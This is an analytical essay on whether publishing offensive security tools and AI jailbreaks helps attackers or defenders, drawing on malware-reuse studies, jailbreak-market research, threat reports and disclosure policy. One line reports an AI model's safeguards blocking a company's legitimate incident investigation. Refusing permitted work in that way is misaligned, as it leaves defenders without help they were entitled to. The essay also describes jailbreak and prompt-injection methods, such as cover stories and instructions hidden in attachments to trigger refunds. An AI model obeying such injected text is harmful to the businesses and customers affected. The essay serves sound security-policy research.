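Published malware reports were not enough to show which groups used which tools, because many tools are libraries, pieces of code built into larger programs, and investigators often overlook them. Litvak therefore searched a database of millions of malware samples for patterns from the tools' compiled code. The same source code produces different machine code depending on the compiler settings, so Litvak compiled the tools with many combinations of settings, as Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* explains. If a matching sample was labeled with a known group's name, the match linked that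 group to the tool.

ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the number of tools as 129. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes 80 projects that Litvak checked for reused code and 29 script-based tools he added from existing reports, for a total of 109. The difference hardly affects the findings, but the 29 script-based tools depend on what other companies chose to report.

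| Kind of tool | Adoption | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running code inside another program's memory | Among the most common | ReflectiveDllInjection, MemoryModule |
| Controlling a computer from a distance | Among the most common | Empire, PowerSploit, Quasar |
| Moving from one computer to others on a network | Common | Mimikatz |
| Getting around Windows' requests for permission | Common | UACME, Win7Elevate |
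| Stealing saved passwords | Rare | None named |

The last row is the most informative. Litvak thought that criminals ignored the free password stealers because underground forums offered better ones. For password stealers, at least, withdrawing the free tools would probably have changed little.

Attackers of every skill level used the free code. The least skilled pasted in pieces they barely understood and forgot to remove text that showed where the code came from. More capable criminals adapted it. Some state-backed groups used free tools to hide. For two years, one such group, Turla, used Metasploit for its first step into a network, because if the attempt failed, investigators would find only a tool anyone could have downloaded.

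Litvak also found that attackers seldom adopted tools that required deeper understanding to use. He advised authors to make their code more complex, or at least to include odd values that defenders can recognise. His example was Mimikatz, which can forge a pass for a Windows network. The forged pass stands out because it is valid for ten years by default, which no normal network would allow.

Both kinds of advice have drawbacks. Complexity also deters the beginners whom publication is supposed to train, and an attacker who understands the code can change the odd value to avoid detection. The second idea still seems better because it doesn't burden honest users and it catches careless attackers, who may be the majority.

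Defenders can also treat the copied code itself as a warning sign, because few legitimate programs contain this kind of code, according to Intezer's *Turning open source against malware* (2020). In June 2020 Intezer searched for programs that used MemoryModule and found many samples from Lazarus, another hacking group, that almost no antivirus product had recognised. The search would not have worked if Lazarus had written its own library. Intezer sells malware analysis, so it benefits from showing that code comparison works, but antivirus companies could check the samples.

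### What changed after 2020

*Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a later study by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, describes three ways attackers use public projects. They may run the whole tool, build their own program on parts of it, or only read it to learn the technique. Antivirus products catch well-known tools fairly often, so attackers who run a whole tool may encrypt it and load it straight into memory.

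In a February 2023 case, a group of suspected Russian attackers who stole from people in the cryptocurrency business assembled much of their malware from public projects. They removed the functions they didn't need and disguised the rest. This saved them much of the programming, though they still had to know how to put the parts together.

The timing of one case is suggestive evidence for the third way. In December 2017, two researchers presented a method of hiding a malicious program behind a legitimate one at the Black Hat Europe conference. Examples soon appeared on GitHub, and by April 2018, only four months after the talk, Kaspersky had found ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) that used the method. But the criminals could have learned it from the talk, so the case doesn't show what difference the published code made. Similarly, withdrawing a tool that extracts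 passwords from memory wouldn't remove what somebody had learned by reading about it.

Hilt and Zahravi also counted GitHub projects for avoiding antivirus software, disguising code and loading malware. The annual count rose from 96 in 2012 to 1,345 in 2023. This growth gives defenders more code to study and attackers a better chance of finding a tool nobody has prepared for. The count does not measure danger, because GitHub itself grew a great deal in those years and, as Hilt and Zahravi note, not every tool advertised as defeating security software works.

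The study also gives reason to doubt that published tools automatically train defenders. It cites security expert Florian Roth's complaint that many red teams show how they broke in but do little to help the organisation detect the next intruder. A company that changes nothing after such a test faces the risk of public tools without getting much of the benefit.

### Does restricting a tool work?

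Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for imitating a skilled intruder. Its owner sells it only to vetted buyers and doesn't publish the source code. If restricting tools kept them away from criminals, criminals should use Cobalt Strike much less than Metasploit, which anyone can download.

In 2020 the research company Recorded Future tracked more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to send orders to infected computers. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were the most common programs on them. Cyware's *Top Penetration Testing Toolkits Abused by Cybercriminals* gives their shares as 13.5 and 10.5 per cent respectively. Criminals mostly used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Even if a vendor checks every customer, one leaked copy can supply thousands of people it never checked.

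Criminals' use of pirated Cobalt Strike is good evidence that sales checks alone don't keep a popular tool from them, but weaker evidence that restriction does nothing. Cobalt Strike may be popular because it is better than Metasploit, and it might have been more popular if it had been free. Pirates also have to find a working copy, risk infecting themselves with someone else's malware, and do without official updates. The owner can also take legal action against pirated copies, as Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft did in an American court in 2023. Open-source developers have no such right, because the licence lets everybody copy the tool.

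Criminals can also switch from Cobalt Strike to other tools. In October 2025 The Hacker News reported that a growing number of attackers, some with links to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, a free program with similar uses. If pressure on pirated copies drives criminals to a free substitute, the number of Cobalt Strike servers will fall faster than the number of attacks.

### Why reuse does not measure harm

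Suppose that 100 gangs use a free tool, and that without it 80 would have bought or written something similar and 20 would have given up. Publication then enabled only 20 of them. The net effect also depends on how many attacks failed because defenders had studied the tool. Litvak's map and the Trend Micro study can help to count the gangs that use a tool, but neither measures how many would have given up without it or how many attacks it helped defenders stop. Litvak doubted that the remote-control tools did much good, but told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was still missing.

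The advice to wait for a fix doesn't depend on those numbers. Publishing exploits early led to earlier attacks without speeding up repairs, so researchers give up little by waiting. But when a tool exploits no particular flaw, there is no patch to wait for, and the same may be true of many prompt injections.

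## Do attackers use public AI attack libraries?

Criminals use jailbreak prompts, and in a few known cases attackers copied the prompts from public sources. There is much less evidence on whether they run open scanners such as garak. A criminal who pastes a prompt from a forum isn't using a probe library, and closing every library wouldn't stop him. Arguments about publication often treat the two practices as the same.

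### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources included Reddit forums, servers on the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets.

The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. About 91 per cent had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average and appeared on seven sources. The researchers think that people copy and alter prompts that work, while prompts that don't work soon disappear.

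Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some Discord users tried to prevent this by asking others not to post their prompts publicly, where AI companies might notice them. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The first version of the study, which used data up to May 2023, therefore described a shift from public platforms to private ones. That shift is less clear in the later data, because after September 2023 more families appeared on websites, where users offered a prompt and a model together as a ready-made chatbot.

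The researchers also tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10% | 48% |

So a public jailbreak could work for months and then mostly fail after one update. When a prompt had stopped working, the November version refused even to do a simple sum that came with it, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Automatically rewording the prompts raised the average success rate back to between 27 and 39 per cent. Three prompts from the smaller families, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. That would fit with OpenAI having learned mostly from the famous prompts, but three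 prompts are too few to be strong evidence.

The study is good evidence that working jailbreaks were easy to find, but it doesn't show who used them. The researchers call the people who shared the jailbreaks adversaries, although many may have been hobbyists like those Inie and colleagues interviewed.

### What the criminal chatbots ran on

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied people who sell AI models for crime. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services, most of which promised to write malware, phishing emails or fake websites. They added 198 chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where users can build a chatbot around somebody else's model, to reach the 212 "malicious services" the study is known for.

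Of the study's 182 jailbreak prompts, 179 came from the public chatbots and three from the underground services. The researchers read 127 of the 179 on the chatbots' own pages and extracted the other 52 from chatbots that kept their prompts hidden.

The test for a malicious chatbot was also fairly loose. A chatbot counted if a text filter flagged its description and it then produced at least one usable piece of malicious code, phishing email or fake website when the researchers asked. Some owners may have wanted to help criminals, and others may have built a rude character for fun. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones, but these counts don't show what people used them for.

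Several of the underground services did not need a jailbreak, so publishing or hiding jailbreaks would have made no difference to them. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT ran on old OpenAI models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, and FreedomGPT ran on an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone can download.

Lin and colleagues compared prompts from the services that did use jailbreaks with public ones, but did not trace where the services' prompts came from. The best evidence of copying is from a service called EscapeGPT. The researchers recovered part of its prompt and found a public jailbreak that gave the model much the same role.

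They also compared malicious code from the services with code that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to public jailbreaks. One program from a service called XXXGPT matched a program from a public jailbreak exactly, apart from the comments. The match is weaker evidence of a shared jailbreak than it seems, because XXXGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, and two different prompts can easily produce the same short program from one model. The comparison also included 3,908 responses from public jailbreaks and only 146 from the services, so a close match was more likely to turn up among the public jailbreak responses.

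The services were often poor. Of the programs they wrote to exploit two known software flaws, 22 compiled and none worked. WormGPT's seller took in about $28,000 in under two months, but the researchers paid for access and never received it. The income is evidence of demand for such a service, not of what it could do. All of this is from 2023, and a service built on a current model could be far more capable.

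### What Google has seen attackers try

Model providers can see what attackers type, so their reports are better evidence of where real attackers get their prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes jailbreak attempts in a section heading as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to Computer Weekly, Google had seen a "handful" of such cases. In one, a hacking group copied public jailbreaks into Google's Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini supplied a routine script for converting data between formats, then refused to write the script in a different language. Fortune (2025) also reports that a group tried several public jailbreaks on Gemini.

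These cases show that attackers do copy public prompts, though copying may not get them very far. We can't tell from them how common it is. Google can recognise a famous jailbreak more easily than one an attacker wrote, so public prompts are probably overrepresented among the attempts it notices.

Instead of using a ready-made jailbreak, attackers can also tell the model a cover story, which takes no special skill to invent. UC Today's *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* describes Chinese groups that had Gemini play a security expert in an invented scenario, then used it to analyse software flaws and plan tests.

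Criminal use of AI has grown a great deal since the first of these reports. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that attackers had mostly used Gemini to work faster until January 2025, but had since begun to try out new AI-enabled malware in real operations. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing use on an "industrial scale". This growth doesn't mean that more attackers are using published attacks, because much of what they ask for, such as help with debugging or background on a target, looks innocent and needs no jailbreak.

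Google also describes an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" and gives the example of Xanthorox, a service that it says is marketed as independent. If Xanthorox actually depends on jailbreaks of other companies' models, its sellers have the same reason as the Discord users to keep their best prompts private.

### Would anyone notice a criminal using garak?

Scanners like garak attack AI applications, rather than using AI to attack something else. Google (2026) wrote in February that it had not seen state-backed groups directly attack leading models or AI products, though it had seen many attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of prompts. If state-backed groups rarely attack AI products, they have little use for a probe library. But Google's finding about these groups doesn't cover ordinary fraudsters, who are a bigger threat to the online shop.

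The Malla study describes no scanners either, but its samples date from February to September 2023. The sellers had little chance to use garak, which was just appearing, or PyRIT, which was not yet public.

Investigators do name open tools when they recognise them. UC Today reports that a China-based attacker tested Hexstrike, which connects AI models to other software through the Model Context Protocol, while asking Gemini how to break into American targets. But Hexstrike doesn't scan models for jailbreaks, and the attacker was interested in ordinary software.

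A criminal who used garak would be much harder to spot. Litvak could find free hacking tools in malware because the compiled code remained in the samples, but a garak probe sends the target only text. The provider might recognise a prompt from garak's library, but the same prompt could have come from a forum, a student or a company testing its own product. If garak's attacker model wrote the prompt during the scan, the provider may not recognise it at all.

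Attackers can also do most of their testing in private. For example, a fraudster who wants to hide a refund instruction in a courier notice could download an open model, give it made-up shop instructions and run garak against it at home until something works. The shop would see one email with an attachment, and its logs would contain no trace of the scan.

Providers could learn more than anyone has published by picking prompts that first appeared in a probe library and checking how often accounts banned for crime sent them before and after publication. They could compare these accounts with ordinary ones, since many of those belong to testers. This method would miss attacks on downloaded models and prompts that criminals had reworded.

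### How a jailbreak differs from a software exploit

Publishing exploits for unpatched software led to earlier attacks, but this doesn't necessarily apply to jailbreaks. The two differ in how people fix them and in how hard they are to find:

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually | Often not, because a reworded attack may work | Often not |
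| Who has to act? | The maker, then often every user | The provider | Everyone who has a copy |
| Can attackers find it themselves? | Often only with skill | Often cheaply | Often cheaply, or they can choose an uncensored model |
| Does it work elsewhere? | On systems with the same flaw | Often on other models | Often on other models |

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it for everyone at once. In Kenna's data, by contrast, Linux users were very slow to fix security flaws. But the provider's change may block only the published wording of an attack, as happened with GPT-3.5.

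Nobody can recall a downloaded model, as a small example in the Malla study illustrates. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired the old models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, presumably for unrelated reasons, and all three services stopped working. FreedomGPT, which ran on a downloadable model, was still available in March. Meta could not have disabled downloaded copies of Llama 2 the way OpenAI retired its own models.

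Transfer between models makes a published jailbreak more dangerous, because a fix by one provider doesn't protect the others. Most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were written for ChatGPT, yet they also worked elsewhere. These are the results for questions about illegal activity:

| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5% | 52% | 100% |
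| GPT-4 | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 13% | 49% | 85% |
| ChatGLM | 11% | 47% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 7% | 53% | 90% |
| Dolly | 77% | 77% | 89% |

Dolly's developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the average jailbreak prompt did not raise the success rate. For the other five models, the average prompt raised it by 36 to 53 percentage points. These six models are old, and later tests found that many published attacks now fail on the best models. But some still transfer, as the LLMail-Inject attacks did to GPT-5.

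Prompt injection is harder to fix than either kind of jailbreak because the model's provider is only partly responsible for the weakness. If somebody publishes a new way to hide instructions in attachments, the provider may train its model to resist it. But the shop, along with thousands of other businesses with similar assistants, may also have to stop its assistant from issuing refunds while it reads attachments. The repair would be more like the slow patching of Linux machines than the sudden change in GPT-3.5.

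### Who gains more from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these differences by asking how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders would each have known and been able to do without it.

How much published knowledge helps attackers depends on whether they would have got it anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether they can understand and use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same things, and also on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

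They also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. If every researcher reasoned like this, the whole field would publish everything. They think researchers should instead ask what policy the whole field should follow. Researchers can still argue that criminals already share a jailbreak among themselves, because in that case attackers have it whether or not researchers publish it.

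Publication helps some attackers more than others. The most skilled would have found the attack themselves, and the least skilled can't use it even after reading about it. The ones who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". How wide this zone is depends on what somebody publishes:

- **A prompt to copy** is usable by almost anyone, but many people could also find a similar one on a forum or make up a cover story.
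- **A scanner with a fixed list of attacks** saves time for someone who can install software and pay for the requests. It adds less if its prompts were already public.
- **A program that writes and adapts attacks** can replace skill that the user doesn't have, so it probably adds the most for a moderately capable fraudster.

Defenders get the same tools and can often use them better. A shop that runs an AI assistant can scan it before launch, read its full instructions and check the payment records after each test attack. A fraudster sees only the replies and risks losing his account. But he needs only one success, and he can use the tools even if the shop has never heard of them. Publishing the tools therefore helps defenders mainly if they run them and fix what they find.

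Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, because patches are usually quick to write and easy to distribute. They expected publishing AI research to help defenders less, and tentatively argued that it would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch. In one example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice.

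This argument doesn't fit jailbreaks very well, since the weakness is in a product that has an owner. The paper predates ChatGPT and is mostly about AI that deceives people. Another of its examples is closer to prompt injection. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete fix was to give up master keys, and each building had to make the change itself. A new injection technique could leave application owners in much the same position if the only reliable defence is to redesign the application.

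By this reasoning, adding an old, widely shared jailbreak of a hosted model to garak helps defenders a bit and gives attackers very little. The case for holding back an attack is much stronger when it is a new injection that works on many applications, or a program that finds such injections automatically. Both judgements depend on how easily attackers could have found the attack, which nobody has measured well.

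Researchers have also copied attacks from people who misused AI and made them available to everybody. Lin and colleagues published all 182 jailbreaks they had collected so that providers could improve their filters. At least 55 of these were probably harder for the public to get before, since three came from underground services and chatbot owners had hidden the other 52. Providers could use the published prompts straight away, but so could criminals who had not bought the underground services.

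### Published attacks as training data

Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack simulation team, has a newer objection to publication. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that blog posts, code and conference talks about hacking can end up in the training data of AI models. Six years ago, beginners who read about a new technique had to set up a lab and practise before they could use it, which gave defenders time to prepare. Now a model that has learned the technique can help a beginner put an attack together much sooner.

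If Fussell is right, the Goldilocks zone gets wider, because people who could not use a publication themselves can now have a model apply it for them. He expects the best work to move into small, trusted groups. This would keep new techniques effective for longer, but beginners would find it harder to learn, and security companies that build their products on public research would need other sources.

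Models trained on published security research could plausibly help criminals, but IBM offers no measurements of this. Fussell's evidence is that some speakers already leave code out of their talks and some toolmakers release their tools only to people they know. This shows that researchers have become more careful, but not that criminals have benefited from such models. He is also writing about hacking in general, not probes for AI models. IBM sells his team's services, and established professionals like them would lose the least if knowledge moved into private groups.

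Training a model on attacks can produce an attacker, and garak's attacker model is an example. But its developers chose the training data for that purpose, which is different from a large model picking up a few jailbreaks among billions of web pages. Developers can also use those pages for defense, by training their models to refuse the published attacks.

Researchers could test Fussell's claim by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the published material about a technique, then measuring how much each model helps beginners carry out the technique on a test system. They should also test both models with web search. If the two models then helped equally well, keeping the material out of the training data would achieve little as long as it remained online.

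## How do publishers limit misuse?

Publishers mostly limit misuse by warning the developer first, waiting before they publish, and leaving out details that an attacker could copy. This works best when somebody can fix the flaw soon. If nobody can, the delay protects few people, and leaving out details makes it harder for honest testers to check their own systems.

### Between full publication and secrecy

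Suppose a researcher finds a new way to hide instructions in attachments, and the online shop's assistant obeys them. She could publish the whole attack today or never mention it to anyone. Most publishers do something in between, often by combining several options:

| Option | What it costs attackers | What it costs honest testers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Almost nothing | Little, but owners get no time to prepare |
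| Tell the developer first | The attack itself, if a fix follows | Time spent finding the right person and answering questions |
| Delay publication | Months without the attack, unless they find it themselves | The same wait, and results for models that may be out of date |
| Publish the method without the prompts | The work of rebuilding the attack | The same work, and results that are hard to repeat |
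| Publish only aggregate results | Most of the work of finding the attack | No way to test their own application for it |
| Give access on application | A convincing false identity, or a search for a leaked copy | Paperwork, waiting and possible refusal |
| Attach licence terms | Very little, if they ignore the terms | Doubt about which uses are legal |
| Keep it secret | All the work of finding the attack | The whole finding |

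Many of these measures create the same extra work for defenders and attackers, so the result depends on who is more able and willing to do it. A bank's security team could probably rebuild an attack from a description. A shop with one programmer probably wouldn't try, but a fraudster who expects to make money might.

According to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), most researchers deliberately omit some components of an exploit, which stops people who can only run finished code. This approach may work less well for a jailbreak than for a conventional exploit, because the missing part can be a paragraph of ordinary English.

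Publishers who require people to apply for access at least have a record of who applied. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains that Hugging Face lets people who upload a model require users to accept a licence and give their contact details. But one approved user can pass copies to everyone else, as happened with Cobalt Strike.

Licence terms are the weakest barrier, since someone willing to commit fraud won't worry about breaking a licence. They can also restrict legitimate uses. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing a clause in the underlying software's licence against political activities. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model's output as legitimate satire.

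### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, chose a mixture of these options for its jailbreak benchmark of October 2026. The benchmark sent eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, first directly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies without an attack − share of safe replies under attack

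On average, the share of safe replies fell from 88.92 to 81.35 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes what the public gets to see:

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories and how they work | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Each model's results | An overall grade and resilience gap | Results by kind of harm or kind of attack |
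| All models together | Results by kind of harm and kind of attack | The individual prompts and replies |
| Judging | The scoring rules and measured error rates | The judging models, their instructions and their thresholds |

The dual-use analysis is an assessment of whether a publication only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. Four criteria help with this assessment: severity (how bad the harm could be), transferability (whether the attack works on other models), scalability (how easily someone can repeat the attack in large numbers) and patchability (whether anyone can fix the weakness).

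MLCommons treats each release as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It also asks whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers are held back by a lack of information or of physical materials. It expects never to publish individual models' results on weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because specialised knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. Content that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, but MLCommons expects to publish individual models' results on it in future, because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

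Withholding the prompts also protects the benchmark, because developers can't train their models on them. This seems a stronger reason than limiting misuse, because MLCommons took its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and attackers can probably find many of the originals. They would mainly learn from the withheld material which versions work best. MLCommons's general safety benchmark has a public set of prompts for practice and a private set for the official test. A probe library could also keep a few probes private.

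These restrictions mean that outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Without special access, they cannot run other detectors on the same replies, as Fujitsu's researchers did with garak. Such a check would be useful because MLCommons says that its judging models tend to classify safe replies as unsafe and that their error rate is still above its target. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence. So far this has included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation, which is less reassuring than a review by an outsider.

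Publishers withhold some information for reasons unrelated to security. MLCommons withholds each model's results by kind of harm because it can't yet calculate a proper margin of error for them. The benchmark has only 24 original requests for each kind of harm, which it rewrites repeatedly, and its judge can answer only yes or no.

### Two findings, two decisions

Two invented findings illustrate how the four criteria apply. In the first, a tester discovers that the shop's code skips the £50 check when a customer replies to an old refund email. In the second, a researcher finds a way to hide instructions in documents that works on most open-weight models.

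| Criterion | The skipped refund check | The hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One shop loses money until it notices | Many businesses could lose money or customers' data |
| Transferability | Low, because other shops run different code | High |
| Scalability | Limited by how quickly the shop notices the payments | High, because a program can send the documents |
| Patchability | One programmer can fix it in a day | Every owner has to act, and nobody can recall the models |

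The tester should tell the shop, wait for the fix and then publish everything, including a probe. By then the attack no longer works, and other shops can check for similar mistakes. A deadline would discourage the shop from ignoring the report.

The second researcher could wait years without seeing a complete fix. She could warn the models' developers and publish a general description of the attack. She could also publish a defence that doesn't depend on the attack's wording, such as removing the assistant's access to refunds while it reads attachments. She could then give the prompts only to people who build filters or test applications. If criminals were already using the attack, withholding the prompts would mainly hurt the businesses under attack.

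The decision might be different if she had found a jailbreak of the same models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards completely. Anyone who can do that gains little from a jailbreak, so keeping the jailbreak secret protects fewer people, even though the weakness is just as hard to patch. The four criteria don't account for this difference, so a publisher also has to ask what attackers could do without the finding, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommended.

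### What researchers do in practice

Many researchers don't discuss these choices at all. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 about attacks on language technology and defences against them:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not discuss ethics | 51% |
| Mentioned possible misuse | 37% |
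| Said that the researchers had told the developer before publication | 0% |
| Provided no usable code | 36% |

The problem is probably smaller than the zero suggests. Some researchers may have told a developer without saying so, and many of the papers covered attacks on old, free models such as Google's BERT, for which it isn't obvious whom to tell. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, reported no warning either. The search terms covered older kinds of attack, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection, and researchers who study those two may behave differently.

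The papers without usable code had no link, a broken link or a repository containing only a description. Some researchers may have withheld their code out of caution, but the broken links look more like neglect.

Lent and colleagues argue that this secrecy also handicaps defenders. Attackers will make time to rebuild an attack that could be profitable, while defenders are busy with alerts and repairs and need something they can run. The argument fits the shop, which might run a finished probe but is unlikely to write one from a research paper. But they also cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That finding supports waiting for a fix at least as much as it supports publishing code. Two of the researchers, Derczynski and Galinkin, also wrote the garak paper, so they have an interest in public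 attack code being accepted.

They advise researchers to contact the developer 60 to 90 days before publication, say in the paper that they did so, and release code where appropriate or explain why not. This is reasonable for one model but harder for a researcher who tests dozens, because each warning needs a separate conversation and retraining a model can be too expensive for the developer to do quickly.

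Developers differ in what they release and when. Garak's contributors normally cite a paper or post for each new probe, so the attack is usually public already. PyRIT supplies methods without a curated library of attacks, 0DIN delays publishing its findings, and OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal.

### When there is no single developer to warn

Warning the developer before release makes sense for an exploit with one target. Happe and colleagues discuss AI agents that look for ways into computer systems on their own. Such an agent has a general goal and a set of tools, and may find a flaw in almost any system, so its maker can't warn everyone affected before releasing it. Programs that invent new attacks on AI applications raise the same problem.

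The paper describes several positions on releasing such tools. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish them so that defenders have to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure (much the same as coordinated disclosure) want to warn the affected company first, which is impractical for these tools. Under structured access, people use a dangerous capability through a service whose owner can monitor and refuse requests. The most cautious position is to withhold a tool if it helps attackers significantly more than defenders.

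A decision to publish can also become wrong later, because a tool that was harmless at release could become dangerous when users connect it to a newer model. Happe and Cito reported that the success rate of cochise, their own hacking agent, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. Happe and colleagues doubt that it is fair to blame the maker for abilities that nobody could have foreseen, but this defense gets weaker as model improvements become easier to predict. Some ethical theories also hold everyone who contributed to the harm fully responsible.

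Publishers generally favour open-weight models because defenders can use and inspect them, but recommend structured access with identity checks for models with offensive abilities. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work and the company had to use an open-weight model.

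### What GitHub allows

Publishers also depend on the site hosting their code, which can remove it. In March 2021 the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, an exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The exploit combined two of four flaws that several hacking groups were already using, according to VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*. GitHub removed the exploit within hours.

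GitHub told CyberScoop that the code broke its rule against "active" exploits. Jang said that publishing it would prompt organisations to install the patch, which was already available. He had also deliberately put errors in the code, though Malwarebytes reports that the exploit needed only slight changes to work.

Critics accused GitHub of protecting its owner, since the site hosted exploits for other companies' products. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins replied that GitHub had removed such exploits before, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Kenna's data on slow repairs partly support the removal, because many servers were probably still unpatched. But other people were trying to publish exploits for the same flaws, so removing one copy may have achieved little.

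GitHub then asked for comments on a draft policy, and security researchers objected that it was too broad. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version in June. The policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools, and GitHub assumes that their authors mean well. It prohibits using GitHub itself to support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims.

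Under its current rules, GitHub may restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It usually does this by requiring users to log in. It removes content only as a last resort, and owners can appeal. GitHub also recommends that authors label harmful material and give a contact address for complaints. Garak and PyRIT fall well within these rules. Promptfoo's position is slightly less clear because many users install it through npm, which GitHub regards as a place for running code rather than for research.

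### Export controls

Governments have tried to control the export of hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also controls it. Happe and colleagues report that researchers and large companies objected because the rules could hinder ordinary security work, such as telling a colleague in another country about a flaw. The United States declined to apply the 2013 wording as written, and the members later narrowed it to allow such work.

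The export rules were aimed at software for breaking into computers, so a list of prompts for testing a chatbot seems far from their purpose, while an agent that breaks into networks is much closer to it. Happe and colleagues want any new controls to define the affected tools narrowly and exempt research. An export rule would also do little about a program that anyone can already download.

### Who may test an AI system?

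Testers can face penalties even if they publish nothing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to American national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In July 2023 several of these companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, but few had done so almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test systems in good faith.

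American testers already had some protection, because in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But Lent and colleagues point out that this is only a policy on prosecution, so the research may still be illegal. It was also unclear how the policy applied to AI. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other businesses, had asked the department for guidance.

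HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant to extend earlier protections for security researchers to AI. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbor doesn't protect people who test the systems of organisations that haven't adopted it. Each adopter also decides which of its systems people may test.

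One company also cannot make promises for another. GitHub warns researchers that the safe harbour for its bounty programme does not bind third parties. If the shop invited outsiders to attack its refund assistant, it could promise not to sue them, but the company that supplies the model could still object to the jailbreaks and close the shop's account. The shop would need to check the supplier's terms before inviting anyone.
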